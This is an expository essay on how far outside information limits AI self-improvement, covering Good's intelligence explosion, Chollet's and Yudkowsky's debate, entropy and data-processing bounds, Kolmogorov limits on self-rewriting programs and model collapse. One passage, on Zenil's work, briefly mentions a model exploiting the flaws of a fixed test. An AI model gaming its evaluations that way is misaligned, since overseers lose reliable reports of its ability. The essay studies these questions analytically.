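# How Far External Information and Environmental Structure Limit an Agent's Self-Improvement

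## What self-improvement is and what it may need from outside

In artificial intelligence, self-improvement is any process in which a system's own activity raises its later ability. The term covers a program that gets better at a game by playing it, a language model that learns from text it wrote itself, and a company whose current AI systems help to build the next ones. The subject attracts interest largely because it might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which each round of improvement makes the next one faster. How likely that is depends in part on how much an improving system needs from its surroundings. A capable system that needs little could improve a lot by thinking alone, but the more it needs, the more its surroundings determine how fast it improves.

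### Good's argument

The best-known version of the argument for an intelligence explosion is in the statistician Irving John Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human in all intellectual activities, including designing machines. It could therefore design better machines than people can, those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good considered this conclusion certain, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, notes that many people have since questioned it.

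Design is an intellectual activity, but Good's argument works only if thought alone is enough to design a better mind. Most engineering also requires information about the physical world. A bridge designer needs a soil survey, and a chip designer needs measurements from manufactured chips. Good writes in his abstract that people need to understand more about the human brain or human thought to design an ultraintelligent machine, and learning about the brain requires observing it. The argument leaves open whether later machines would have similar needs when they design their successors.

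### Three cases of self-improvement

Researchers usually describe a learning system as an agent in an environment. The agent chooses actions, and the environment is whatever responds to them. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a row of coins of unknown bias. At each step the agent picks a coin to toss, and the environment returns heads or tails. Formally, the agent is a rule that turns the history into probabilities for the next action, and the environment is a rule that turns the history and that action into probabilities for the next observation. The agent has improved if its later choices are better because of what the earlier tosses revealed.

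DQN (deep Q-network), a program that learnt to play arcade games by practising, fits this picture directly. Its actions are joystick movements and its observations are screen images. In the simplified version that Lu and colleagues describe, a neural network estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the reward could be the change in the game's score. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random. It stores its recent experience and uses it to adjust the network. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and changes its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward. DQN generates all of its own experience, but the game determines what each movement leads to.

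Language models are a less clear-cut case. A model first gains ability from pretraining, in which its developer adjusts it to predict the next word across a very large body of existing text. The developer can then have the model write new text and train it on a selection of that text. If a program makes the selection by running the model's code, or a person makes it by reading the model's essays, the model receives an external signal, meaning information from something other than the learner. If the model makes the selection by grading its own work, and no other information enters, the process is an isolated loop.

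A closed system is easy to confuse with an isolated loop. *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) discusses "closed systems", which receive nothing from the outside world. Its worked example contains an agent that writes mathematical proofs, a list of theorems to prove, and a proof checker that awards a point for each valid new proof. Nothing enters the system as a whole, but the agent inside it keeps receiving verdicts it did not produce, so its loop is not isolated by the definition above. Claims about what "closed" systems can or cannot do often depend on where the author draws the boundary.

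*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed external evaluator. The survey covers only a sample of published work and cannot include research that companies keep private.

In the remaining case, a whole laboratory improves itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats Good's idea in *Speculations* as a feedback process in technological development, which people, AI agents, automated tests and computers can carry on together, although others sometimes read it as a forecast about one program rewriting its own code. On the feedback reading, a laboratory improves itself only if the improvements from one cycle add to its capacity for making the next. Heavy use of AI in research is not enough to show this, even when, as Anthropic reports, its model Claude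 writes over 80% of the company's merged code. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the feedback with three quantities: how strongly better AI raises later research productivity, how much harder further progress becomes as capability advances, and how long an improvement takes to add to research capability, including the time to train, evaluate and deploy the successor.

What counts as outside varies from case to case. For DQN, it is everything beyond the program. A laboratory includes its test suites, staff and computers, but still depends on things outside it, such as chip factories, customers and the results of experiments.

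### What the surroundings can supply

An agent's surroundings can supply facts, such as the bias of a particular coin or the melting point of an alloy. These facts could have been otherwise, so the agent has to observe them or learn them from someone who has.

They can also supply structure, meaning regularities or rules that make prediction and search possible. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) gives a simple example from the telegraph. In English, the letter E has a frequency of about 0.12 and W about 0.02, so Morse code saves time by giving E its shortest signal, a single dot. If all letters were equally common and each were independent of the ones before it, no code could achieve such a saving. However much of such a stream a learner stored, the next letter would be as hard to guess as the first.

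Chen and colleagues include checks on success in their definition of self-improvement, because a version is only "better" according to some evaluator. Schaul likewise holds that a process without feedback is only self-modification. A verifier is anything that checks an answer independently of the model that produced it, such as a proof checker, a test suite or the rules of a game.

Finally, some interactions take time. A clinical trial runs for as long as the patients take to respond, and a large training run can occupy a computing cluster for weeks. A faster computer can speed up a simulated game, but not a patient's response to treatment. Lu and colleagues observe that learning in a simulation is usually limited by model size and available computation, whereas learning in a real environment is often limited by data efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of data.

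Discussions tend to treat these as one because a single experiment may provide them all, but an agent can have some without the others. A chess program has rules to exploit and a perfect check in the final result, needs no further facts, and can play as fast as its hardware allows. A team developing a drug may know plenty of chemistry and still wait years to learn whether the drug works.

### Bits, entropy and mutual information

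The standard unit of information is the bit, a word Shannon credits to the statistician J. W. Tukey. Shannon measured the information in a message by the logarithm of the number of messages that could have been sent, and using base 2 gives the result in bits. One bit settles a choice between two equally likely alternatives, and each additional bit doubles the number of alternatives that can be told apart. A telegraph symbol drawn from a set of 32 carries five bits, because 2⁵ is 32.

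Suppose one of 1,024 equally likely rules governs some process. Since 1,024 is 2¹⁰, identifying the right rule takes 10 bits. A yes/no answer gives at most one bit, so no questioner, however clever, can guarantee to finish in fewer than ten questions. Ten are enough if each question halves the remaining candidates.

Entropy extends the count to alternatives that are not equally likely. It is the average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is the probability of each:

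H(X) = Σ p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

The entropy of the 1,024 equally likely rules is 10 bits. If one rule had a probability of one half and the other 1,023 shared the rest equally, it would be only about 6 bits. Such prior knowledge reduces how much the learner has to find out.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In symbols, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), where H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. The answer to "is the rule in the first half of the list?" reduces the entropy from 10 bits to 9, so it carries one bit about the rule. The answer to "is it rule number 7?" is almost certainly no, so it carries about 0.011 bits on average. If the answer to the first question is randomly wrong one time in ten, it carries only about 0.53 bits. A long record of dice rolls unrelated to the process carries zero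 bits about the rule.

### Information and computation

These measures count how much the evidence determines but not the work needed to figure out what it determines, and the two amounts can differ greatly.

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) shows how far an agent can be from computing an answer that its information already determines. Chess involves no chance after the choice of colours, and both players can see the whole position, so every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black or a draw with best play. Given the rules, the entropy of that verdict is zero. In principle, a machine could find the verdict and a best move by following every line of play to the end and working backwards. But with about 30 legal moves in a typical position, a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 such pairs gives about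 10¹²⁰. Shannon calculated that a machine checking one line every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move.

Having many positions does not by itself make a game of perfect information hard to solve. In Nim, players take matches from piles, and the winner can be found by writing the number of matches in each pile in binary, one above the other, and counting the 1s in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. The rules of chess also settle its outcome, but there is no known formula for finding it quickly.

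A learner can therefore improve greatly without any new facts. AlphaZero, a program that learnt chess by playing against itself, started with only the rules and a learning algorithm, used no human games and reached superhuman strength. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that, under Shannon's theory, this training seems to add little or no information, since deterministic processing cannot increase entropy. They attribute this odd result to an assumption of unlimited computing power. An observer with that much power would gain nothing from AlphaZero's training, because it could already derive everything from the rules. Anyone else would be much better off with the trained program than with a short description of the algorithm, because producing the program takes thousands of hours of computation on specialised chips.

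The coins differ from chess because calculation alone cannot reveal the bias of a coin that nobody has tossed or otherwise examined.

### Three claims about the limits

The strongest claim is that a lack of outside input stops self-improvement. Zenil (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, gives the information-theoretic basis for it: computation cannot create information about an external mechanism from nothing. He also grants that more search, or a better way of representing the problem, can reveal consequences already implicit in fixed data. By this principle, an agent cannot learn the coin's bias by reflection, though it may still get better at chess. Schaul takes nearly the opposite position, arguing that a closed system can go vastly beyond its initial data if its feedback is informative and stays aligned with the real goal,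 its experience is broad enough, and it has sufficient resources. His is a position paper rather than an experiment, and he concedes that no training method for language models in 2024 had good enough feedback for this. Some of the disagreement is about what counts as outside input, since Schaul allows the designer to build a reliable checker into the system at the start.

Even if true, the claim would bear less on an intelligence explosion than its wording suggests, because a laboratory runs experiments, buys data and hears from its users rather than working as an isolated loop. Chen and colleagues similarly note that none of the sceptical results they collect limits what bounded self-improvement can do when combined with human direction.

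A weaker claim is that dependence on the outside slows self-improvement without stopping it, because the agent has to wait for measurements and trials that greater intelligence cannot eliminate. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated search through a technology tree, in which confirming one item opens up others. A better strategy confirms the most useful items early, but it cannot push the number of confirmations below a fixed minimum, so it speeds up the search by a constant factor at most. The minimum is built into the model, so the simulation cannot show that real research has one or how high it is. The size of the effect matters for this claim, because a delay that turns a month into a year would be very different from one that turns it into a century.

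The remaining claim is that self-improvement may continue, perhaps quickly, but only in fields where something can check success. Chen and colleagues report that, across the work they surveyed, self-training works for code and mathematics, where answers can be checked, and degrades where they cannot. A system limited in this way might become better than any mathematician at proving theorems without getting better at judging which theorems are worth proving. How much this would limit the system depends on whether skill gained in checkable fields carries over to others, and on how many fields people can build reliable checks for.

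## Intelligence as a product of body, culture and surroundings

Good's argument treats intelligence as something a machine has and can increase by redesigning itself. François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the deep-learning library Keras, thinks this is a misunderstanding of intelligence. In a 2017 essay, "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", he argued that a brain is only one part of a system that also includes a body, an upbringing and a culture. On his account, improving the brain alone would achieve little, just as speeding up the conveyor belt does not make a factory line more productive. In AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he complains that people who talk of an intelligence explosion treat intelligence as a property that can be considered in isolation, like the height of a building.

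Yudkowsky quoted Chollet's essay at length and answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He agrees that minds need surroundings and knows of no major writer on the subject who thinks otherwise. But he disputes that this need would stop a machine from becoming far more capable than people, or even slow it down much.

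### The no-free-lunch theorem

Chollet's most abstract argument relies on David Wolpert's "no free lunch" theorem, which says that all problem-solving methods, including random guessing, do equally well on average across every possible problem, if each problem counts equally. Chollet concluded that there is no such thing as general intelligence, only skill at particular kinds of problem.

Three coin tosses, for example, can produce eight sequences. If all eight are equally likely and the first two tosses are heads, the full sequence is equally likely to be HHH or HHT, so any rule for predicting the third toss will be right half the time. The same is true after any history of any length, so a rule that does well on some sequences must do badly on others.

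But counting every sequence equally is a strong assumption. Yudkowsky points out that someone who made it would still give even odds on the next toss after seeing a thousand heads in a row. Nearly all possible sequences are patternless, so an average over all of them is almost entirely an average over noise. For example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tosses but fewer than 2⁸⁰ computer programs shorter than 80 bits, so such programs can produce fewer than one in a million of the sequences.

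The theorem therefore applies to a world in which the past does not help predict the future. People would be helpless there too. In the actual world, Yudkowsky notes, people can work on the Moon, where their ancestors never lived, because electrons have the same charge there as on Earth and lessons from experience still apply. In a world with such regularities, one method can still outperform another on almost every problem. But the theorem does show that a learner must assume some regularity to learn anything from data.

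### Three ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky compares several predictors to show how one can be more general than another. The simplest always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it never learns anything about any other coin.

Laplace's rule of succession starts without a favourite. It treats every possible bias between 0 and 1 as equally likely at first, and updates on each toss. After M heads and N tails, it gives

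P(next toss is heads) = (M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

Before any tosses, the rule gives heads a probability of one half. After four heads and no tails, it gives tails a probability of 1/6. After 146 heads in 200 tosses, it gives heads a probability of 147/202, or about 0.728, which is nearly what the first predictor assumed from the start. After only 14 heads in 200, it gives 0.074.

To see how much the differences matter, we can score each predictor by adding up log₂(1/p) over 200 tosses, where p is the probability it gave to the result that occurred. The total is in bits, and lower is better.

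| Result of 200 tosses | Always 0.5 | Always 0.73 | Laplace's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 146 heads, no other pattern | 200 | 168 | 172 |
| 14 heads, no other pattern | 200 | 358 | 78 |
| 100 heads, no other pattern | 200 | 234 | 204 |
| Heads and tails alternate | 200 | 234 | 204 |

Knowing the bias of the 0.73 coin in advance saves only about four bits over the whole run. When the coin is fair and there is nothing to learn, Laplace's rule does about four bits worse than a predictor that does not learn. Yudkowsky is right that this no-free-lunch penalty is small.

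In the last row, Laplace's rule misses the pattern because it counts heads and tails but ignores their order, so it keeps giving roughly even odds however long HTHTHT continues. A person would soon notice the alternation and predict each toss with near certainty. A simple program could do the same by applying Laplace's rule to whether each toss differs from the one before, and its total would be about 9 bits. The program could also keep the ordinary rule. A predictor that gives both rules equal weight at first, then adjusts the weights according to each rule's success, never does more than one bit worse than the better of the two.

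One can extend the series up to Solomonoff induction, an idealised method for finding any pattern that a short program can generate. All of these predictors need an environment that has patterns in it, but the more general ones succeed in many more environments and perform only slightly worse in the rest.

### A definition that includes the environment

The same reasoning applies to agents that act. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it with a weighted sum:

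Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

π is the agent and μ is an environment. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, capped at 1. The sum covers every such environment that a computer could in principle simulate. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves an environment's weight, so one that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

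IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it performs superbly in one fairly complex environment but achieves nothing in any other. An agent that merely records which actions were rewarded after each observation scores higher, though it still misses some simple patterns. For example, Legg and Hutter describe an environment that rewards the agent whenever its action differs from its previous one. The basic agent cannot learn this pattern because it doesn't take its own last action into account, but a version with a slightly longer memory can.

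Legg and Hutter argue that the no-free-lunch objection does not apply to their measure because they do not weight all environments equally. They justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. This criticism has some force, since the ranking depends on the weights, and someone who gave chess enough weight could put Deep Blue near the top. K also cannot be computed exactly, so the formula is a definition rather than a usable test. Even so, the measure undermines the inference that there is no general intelligence because intelligence depends on the environment. It is meaningless without environments, yet it still ranks some agents far above others.

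### Bodies and upbringing

Chollet's other arguments start from observations about people and animals. He doubts that a newborn human brain, placed in the body of an octopus at the bottom of the sea, would learn to use eight limbs or survive more than a few days. Such a brain is built for a body with hands that grab, a mouth that sucks and eyes in a moving head.

Yudkowsky calls this an empirical question and uses the coin to illustrate two possibilities. The part of the brain that controls movement may be like the predictor that always predicts 0.73, or like Laplace's rule with 72 heads and 26 tails already counted, which also starts at 0.73 but can change. He suggests that another thousand tosses would be enough for the latter to learn a bias of 0.07. This is optimistic, because by the formula its estimate would still be about 0.13, and it would need around 10,000 tosses to reach 0.077.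 Laplace's rule with no earlier tosses gets that close in about 200. A mind that is well prepared for one body could therefore learn to control another much more slowly than a mind with no preparation, though it would eventually learn.

People can also work around their reflexes. They learn to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, and Yudkowsky expects that they could learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console, or write machine-learning software to do it for them. A commenter in the forum discussion *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion* mocks the general form of Chollet's argument by saying that, if a computer needs a keyboard and mouse to operate, a faster processor must be useless without a better keyboard and mouse. The comparison does not fit cases where the input is the bottleneck, such as a robot with a poor camera, but it does show that a part can be necessary without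 being what limits the system.

Chollet argues that human intelligence also needs a human upbringing, citing feral children. He writes that children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and cannot learn language when they return to society, though he admits that the evidence is scarce. Yudkowsky does not deny this dependence but questions what it implies. He compares it to the brain's visual system, which fails to develop properly without light although much of its structure is genetic. Nearly all of our ancestors grew up with both light and other people, so evolution did not select for brains that could develop without either. The cases of feral children therefore cannot show how much information culture supplies, or whether a designer could build that information in.

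For AI, the more relevant difference is how a system acquires a culture. A child needs years with other people to do this. A language model also depends on human culture, but it gets a good deal of that culture from its pretraining text, and its developer can then copy the finished model any number of times.

### What very intelligent people achieve

Chollet argues that if the brain were the limit on achievement, people with extremely high IQs would solve problems that others thought unsolvable and gain enormous power, but most of them don't. In AI Podcast Clips, he says that Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right time, and that Einstein could easily have remained a patent clerk. Boaz Barak (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*, accepts this part of the argument, agreeing that the individuals who changed history usually needed more than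 intelligence. He gives the sad story of the prodigy William James Sidis as an example.

The observation is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because major discoveries are so rare. If one in a thousand people with very high IQs made such a discovery, compared with one in a million other people, a very high IQ would make a discovery a thousand times more likely, but 999 in a thousand people who had one would still not make a discovery.

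Yudkowsky's main reply is that human brains are all very similar. Suppose a new mental ability needed ten genetic components, each of which half the population had. Only about one person in a thousand would have the full set, which is too few for natural selection to favour the components strongly. Complicated mental machinery must therefore be common to nearly everyone, and Einstein cannot have had much that other people lack. His brain was also not 100 times larger than normal or 10,000 times faster. Yudkowsky argues that the gap between humans and chimpanzees is a better guide to what a larger difference could do, and that nobody would infer from the cleverest chimpanzee that humans could never reach the Moon.

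This reply seems right that a narrow range of human ability tells us little about minds far outside it. But the comparison with chimpanzees is also flawed, because people and chimpanzees differ in culture as well as in brains. Humans could reach the Moon only after accumulating knowledge for thousands of years, as Chollet would emphasise.

### Ability stored in civilisation

Chollet holds that most human ability is outside the brain, in language, books, mathematics, computers and institutions. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago would probably have spoken one language with fewer than 5,000 words, would never have learnt to read, and would have met few intellectual challenges. He concludes that civilisation as a whole will produce superhuman AI, and that a single such AI will be no more able to design a better AI alone than a single person is today.

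In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a broader ability to solve problems with the help of things like technological artefacts. They write that human intelligence has not changed much. If so, nearly everything people can do today that their distant ancestors could not is a gain in techne.

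The historical part of this argument is hard to dispute, but Yudkowsky rejects the inference that no single system could outdo what many people have built together. In three days of play against itself, the program AlphaGo Zero surpassed the knowledge that Go players had accumulated over generations. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online with the help of four chess masters. In his view, speech connects brains so slowly that a group wastes much of its members' ability, and an AI with fast connections between its parts would not have this handicap.

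Kasparov's win shows that groups combine their abilities badly. It doesn't show that he could have done without civilisation, because he had studied the games of earlier masters. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its programmers had given it the complete rules of Go, which determine who has won. A designer of AI systems has no equivalent rules from which to derive the best design. Yudkowsky asks his opponents to explain why designing AI should be different from playing Go. One possible reason is the need to run experiments, though how much difference this makes depends on how many are needed and how long they take.

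Chollet adds that civilisation has long been improving itself, since better tools help to make better tools, and that this has produced only linear progress. Barak disagrees, believing that this same feedback has been accelerating scientific progress, as when quantum physics led to better computers, which then helped physicists. He also thinks that a simulated population of average people would speed up discovery if it were large and fast enough. Barak accepts much of Chollet's account of where human ability comes from and still expects acceleration, so the account does not by itself settle how fast improvement happens.

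### Intelligence as efficiency

Two years after the essay, Chollet changed his position considerably in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), where he defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. He argued that skill alone is a poor measure because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying vast amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found within days reliable ways to beat it.

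In simplified notation, his formula for a system's intelligence over a chosen set of tasks is

I = average over tasks of [ v · s · Σ p(C) · G / (P + E) ]

Here s is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and v is the value we place on reaching it. The sum covers the courses of training C that get the system to that level, each weighted by its probability p(C). G is how far the solution differs from what the training examples and the system's initial design already provide. P stands for priors, the part of the solution that was in the system at the start, and E for experience, the relevant new information the system received during training.

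Chollet defines G, P and E in terms of program length. Suppose the shortest program for solving a task is 1,000 bits long, and the system's initial design leaves 700 of those bits to be specified. Its priors (P) are then 0.3. If it learns the task from another 200 bits of relevant information, its experience (E) is 0.2 and the denominator, P + E, is 0.5. A slower learner with the same priors might need 700 bits of relevant information, which makes the denominator 1.0. All else being equal, the first system is twice as intelligent.

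Under this definition, intelligence still depends on surroundings, because a system can't be scored without tasks and training. But one system can be more intelligent than another with the same surroundings, priors and experience. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's claim that nobody can raise intelligence by tuning the brain alone, because a learning algorithm that gets more skill from the same data would raise intelligence that way.

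Chollet now also treats the no-free-lunch theorem much as his critics do. He notes that it assumes a uniform distribution over problems, which does not describe the tasks that matter in our universe. He treats generality as a matter of degree. He sees no reason in principle why human efficiency should be an upper limit, and he accepts that people may build systems that generalise better than humans or handle a wider range of tasks.

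Chollet considers human intelligence specialised. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but bad at finding the longest one. They can pack shapes together in two dimensions, less well in three, and hardly at all in four. He therefore rejects Legg and Hutter's single scale for every possible agent and wants to measure AI against humans, on tasks that humans can do.

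His test for this, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The test-taker sees an average of about three examples of one grid turning into another and has to apply the same change to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, counting and simple geometry. Each has a different rule, to limit the value of practice.

Not everyone accepts the definition or the test. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that intelligence in the ordinary sense is just efficient learning, though it accepts such learning as one sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the puzzles may measure a talent for that kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. In a 2025 remark on Simon Willison's Weblog, Chollet himself called the first version of ARC the most basic test of its kind and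 said people overlook how simple it was.

### How much dependence

The 2019 formula accounts for how much experience a learner needs, which the 2017 arguments do not. This omission is Yudkowsky's central complaint about the essay. He accepts as a mathematical truth that a general learner needs some experience to master a specific problem, but it doesn't follow that the learner needs a lot, or that getting it takes three decades instead of three days. A mind may need an octopus body, an upbringing or a library, but we can't infer a limit on its growth from that need unless we also know how quickly it can get them.

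In AI Podcast Clips, Chollet says that improving one part of a system with many interdependent parts always exposes a new bottleneck. This may well be true, but it too leaves open how much the system improves before the new bottleneck limits it. The gain could be anything from negligible to enormous. Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new experiments in physics or biology. He suggests that their progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would have to wait for their programs to run.

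If research time consists of thinking, which becomes 1,000 times faster, and waiting, which does not change, then Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain requires waiting to take up just under 2% of the time at the outset. If waiting takes up a fifth of the time, the gain is about fivefold, and if it takes up half, the gain is about twofold. Chollet does not estimate this share.

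## What a system can gain by thinking without new data

A researcher who thinks 1,000 times faster gains most where thinking can replace waiting for new data. For example, thinking is enough to determine whether a number is prime. For other questions, no amount of thought is enough, and a few short theorems show why. The theorems are not in dispute, but people disagree about what they imply for a machine that improves itself.

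### The data-processing inequality

Take a language model that trains only on its own writing. Let P(t) be the model after round t, including its weights and anything else it carries over, such as stored text. In each round the model writes some text, using random numbers to choose among possible words, and a training program turns that text into the next model, P(t+1). Let X be something about the outside world, such as the melting point of a new alloy. The data-processing inequality for this loop is

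I(X; P(t+1)) ≤ I(X; P(t))

In other words, a round of training can never leave the model with more information about the alloy than it had before.

To prove it, we can count the information that the two versions hold jointly about X in two ways, where the vertical bar means "for someone who already has":

I(X; P(t), P(t+1)) = I(X; P(t)) + I(X; P(t+1) | P(t))

I(X; P(t), P(t+1)) = I(X; P(t+1)) + I(X; P(t) | P(t+1))

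The last term of the first line is zero, because the new version comes from the old one and some random numbers that have nothing to do with the alloy. Equating the two lines gives

I(X; P(t+1)) = I(X; P(t)) − I(X; P(t) | P(t+1))

The subtracted term is the information about X that the old version had and the new one has lost. Mutual information is never negative, so the total can only fall or stay the same.

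Suppose the unknown is again one of 1,024 equally likely rules, and the model's data establish only that the right one is in the first half of the list. After many rounds on its own output, the model may assign all its probability to rule 7. That answer has a 1 in 512 chance of being right, the same as a random guess from the first half.

The proof relies on four assumptions. X must have a probability distribution, since there is nothing to learn about a quantity that is already certain. P(t) must include everything that passes between rounds, because a model that can return to its original training text may recover facts that an earlier round lost. The random numbers must be unrelated to X. The training procedure must not change in response to X, but developers can easily break this condition without noticing. For example, a developer who tries ten settings and keeps the model that does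 best on measurements of real alloys has let information into the loop, though at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits.

If someone grades the model's text, the verdicts G(t) add a term:

I(X; P(t+1)) ≤ I(X; P(t)) + I(X; G(t) | P(t))

A hundred yes/no verdicts can therefore add at most 100 bits, and fewer if the model could have predicted some of them. If the model already has a proof checker's complete code, every verdict follows from what it has, so the extra term is zero whatever X is. The verdicts can still be very useful for training, even though they add no information by this measure.

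### Programs that rewrite themselves

Mutual information requires probabilities, but a related measure, Kolmogorov complexity, applies to a single object. An object's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it. A sequence of a million alternating heads and tails has a very low K, because a short program can print it. A sequence of a million random tosses almost always has a K of about a million. The choice of programming language changes K by at most a constant, the length of a program that translates one language into the other.

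In *Complexity and Intelligence*, Yudkowsky describes an objection to self-improving minds based on Kolmogorov complexity (K). A commenter on the forum post *Contra Anton on Kolmogorov complexity and recursive self improvement* gives the basic step. If program p outputs program q, then K(q) can exceed K(p) by at most a constant, because a short program can run p and then run whatever p produces.

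If we simply repeated this step, we would add the constant once per round, which would allow a large gain over a million rounds. A better construction adds it only once. Start with the first version, p₀, and an instruction to run it, run its output, and so on, t times. This rebuilds version t exactly, so

K(pₜ) ≤ K(p₀) + log₂ t + 2 log₂ log₂ t + c

The number t takes about log₂ t bits to write down. The next term is the number of bits needed to mark where t ends, and c is the fixed length of the instruction. For a million rounds, log₂ t is about 20 bits, and marking the end takes about nine more. Doubling the number of rounds adds roughly one bit. If the program itself determines when to stop, this growth disappears, because rerunning the first version also reproduces the stopping point.

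The logarithmic bound comes from Matt Mahoney's work on recursively self-improving programs, which he discussed on SL4, a mailing list about advanced AI. In *Is there a model for RSI?*, posted in June 2008, Mahoney (2008) asked whether anyone had a model of recursive self-improvement in which agents had to work out for themselves how to improve. He ruled out programs that mutate at random while an external test picks the survivors. That September he announced a program of his own, which he called "rather trivial". A reply signed Denis in *A model of RSI* (2008) argued that a program rewriting itself is only an illusion. A program that solves the Tower of Hanoi puzzle keeps a changing list of moves still to make. An observer could mistake that list for a program that rewrites itself, but the program that manages the list never changes. The bound uses the same idea, since a million self-written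 versions amount to one program and a counter.

All this assumes that the program receives no input and uses no random numbers. A program that copies a million coin tosses into its own code gains about a million bits of K, but it learns only the results of those tosses, so higher complexity is not in itself an improvement. *Contra Anton* makes the converse point that a successor with lower complexity need not be worse. It adds that K doesn't measure running time, although speed is an obvious target for self-improvement.

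Complexity does limit one kind of ability. The commenter notes that a predictor needs a high K to learn every sequence up to a high level of complexity. For any predictor, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what it predicts. The predictor gets every term wrong, yet a program for the sequence needs only a copy of the predictor and an instruction to reverse its answers. Every predictor therefore fails on some sequence hardly more complex than itself, and 20 extra bits will not change that. But this matters only if such sequences occur. An opponent with a copy of the predictor could produce one, but there is little reason to expect them in physics or in English text.

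### Zenil's argument about language models

Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, uses the data-processing inequality as part of a broader argument that language models cannot improve indefinitely by training on their own output. He describes each round's training data as a mixture. A fraction α comes from the real distribution, P, and the rest comes from the current model's distribution, Q. If the learner fits the mixture perfectly and α stays constant, then after t rounds

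Qₜ = (1 − (1 − α)ᵗ) P + (1 − α)ᵗ Q₀

With 10% real data, the original model's share falls below 1% after 44 rounds. So in the ideal case, a modest but steady supply of real data is enough. Zenil's argument addresses the case where α shrinks towards zero, which he takes to be what people mean when they predict a technological singularity.

He argues that in that case rare items disappear and errors accumulate. An expression that occurs in one text in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a sample of 1,000 texts, and a model that reproduces its sample closely will then never write it again. Errors accumulate because each round shifts the model's average slightly at random, and only real data correct these shifts. Without real data, the average follows a random walk, so if the shifts are independent and equally large, the typical error after 100 rounds is ten times the error after one.

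Zenil's argument does not support his conclusion that intelligence cannot grow in such a loop. He treats falling entropy as a sign of decline, and it often is, but entropy also falls when a model stops giving wrong answers. A perfect chess player who always chose the same best move in a given position would have zero entropy. His theorem on entropy applies to a model that imitates its own output indiscriminately, not to one that selects its better answers.

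Zenil also makes a large exception for formal, executable environments that contain the truth, where his impossibility results do not apply. He grants that AlphaZero could improve without outside data because the rules of the game gave it a reliable check. In other settings, he warns that a judge that is itself a learned model can degrade in the same way, and that a model can exploit the flaws of a fixed test. Both dangers are real, but Zenil goes too far in requiring a perfect check. The inequality requires only that a verdict carry some information, which human graders and laboratory instruments can supply even though they sometimes make mistakes.

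Zenil proposes searching for short programs that could have generated the data. The data-processing inequality still applies to this search, contrary to his claim, because the search is a computation on the same data and the proof holds for any computation. The search might still add the kind of knowledge he describes when he compares a language model, which predicts what a Python script will output, with a symbolic system, which runs the script. He counts the result of running it as new knowledge. That seems reasonable, but the gain comes from computation, as in AlphaZero's training, and adds no information in Shannon's sense.

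### The limit from computability

Some problems cannot be solved by any program, even with unlimited time. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide whether any given program will eventually stop. Chien-Ping Lu (2026), in *The Computational Boundary of Inference*, asks whether a system could get past such limits by repeatedly revising itself.

Let A be a fixed source of answers to some class of yes/no questions, and let C(A) be the set of all problems that a program can solve with A's help. Lu models a self-improving system as a rule, itself computable with A's help, that turns each program into the next. Every program in the series still relies only on A, so it can solve only problems in C(A), which does not include the halting problem for programs that use A. Rewriting the improver or the evaluator does not remove this limit, because one ordinary program using A could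 simulate the whole process.

The limit does not apply if the system may keep revising its answers forever. It can start by answering "runs forever" for every program, simulate them all, and change a program's answer to "stops" if that program stops. Each answer changes at most once and ends up correct. But nobody can always tell whether a "runs forever" answer is final, so the method is not a usable solution to the halting problem.

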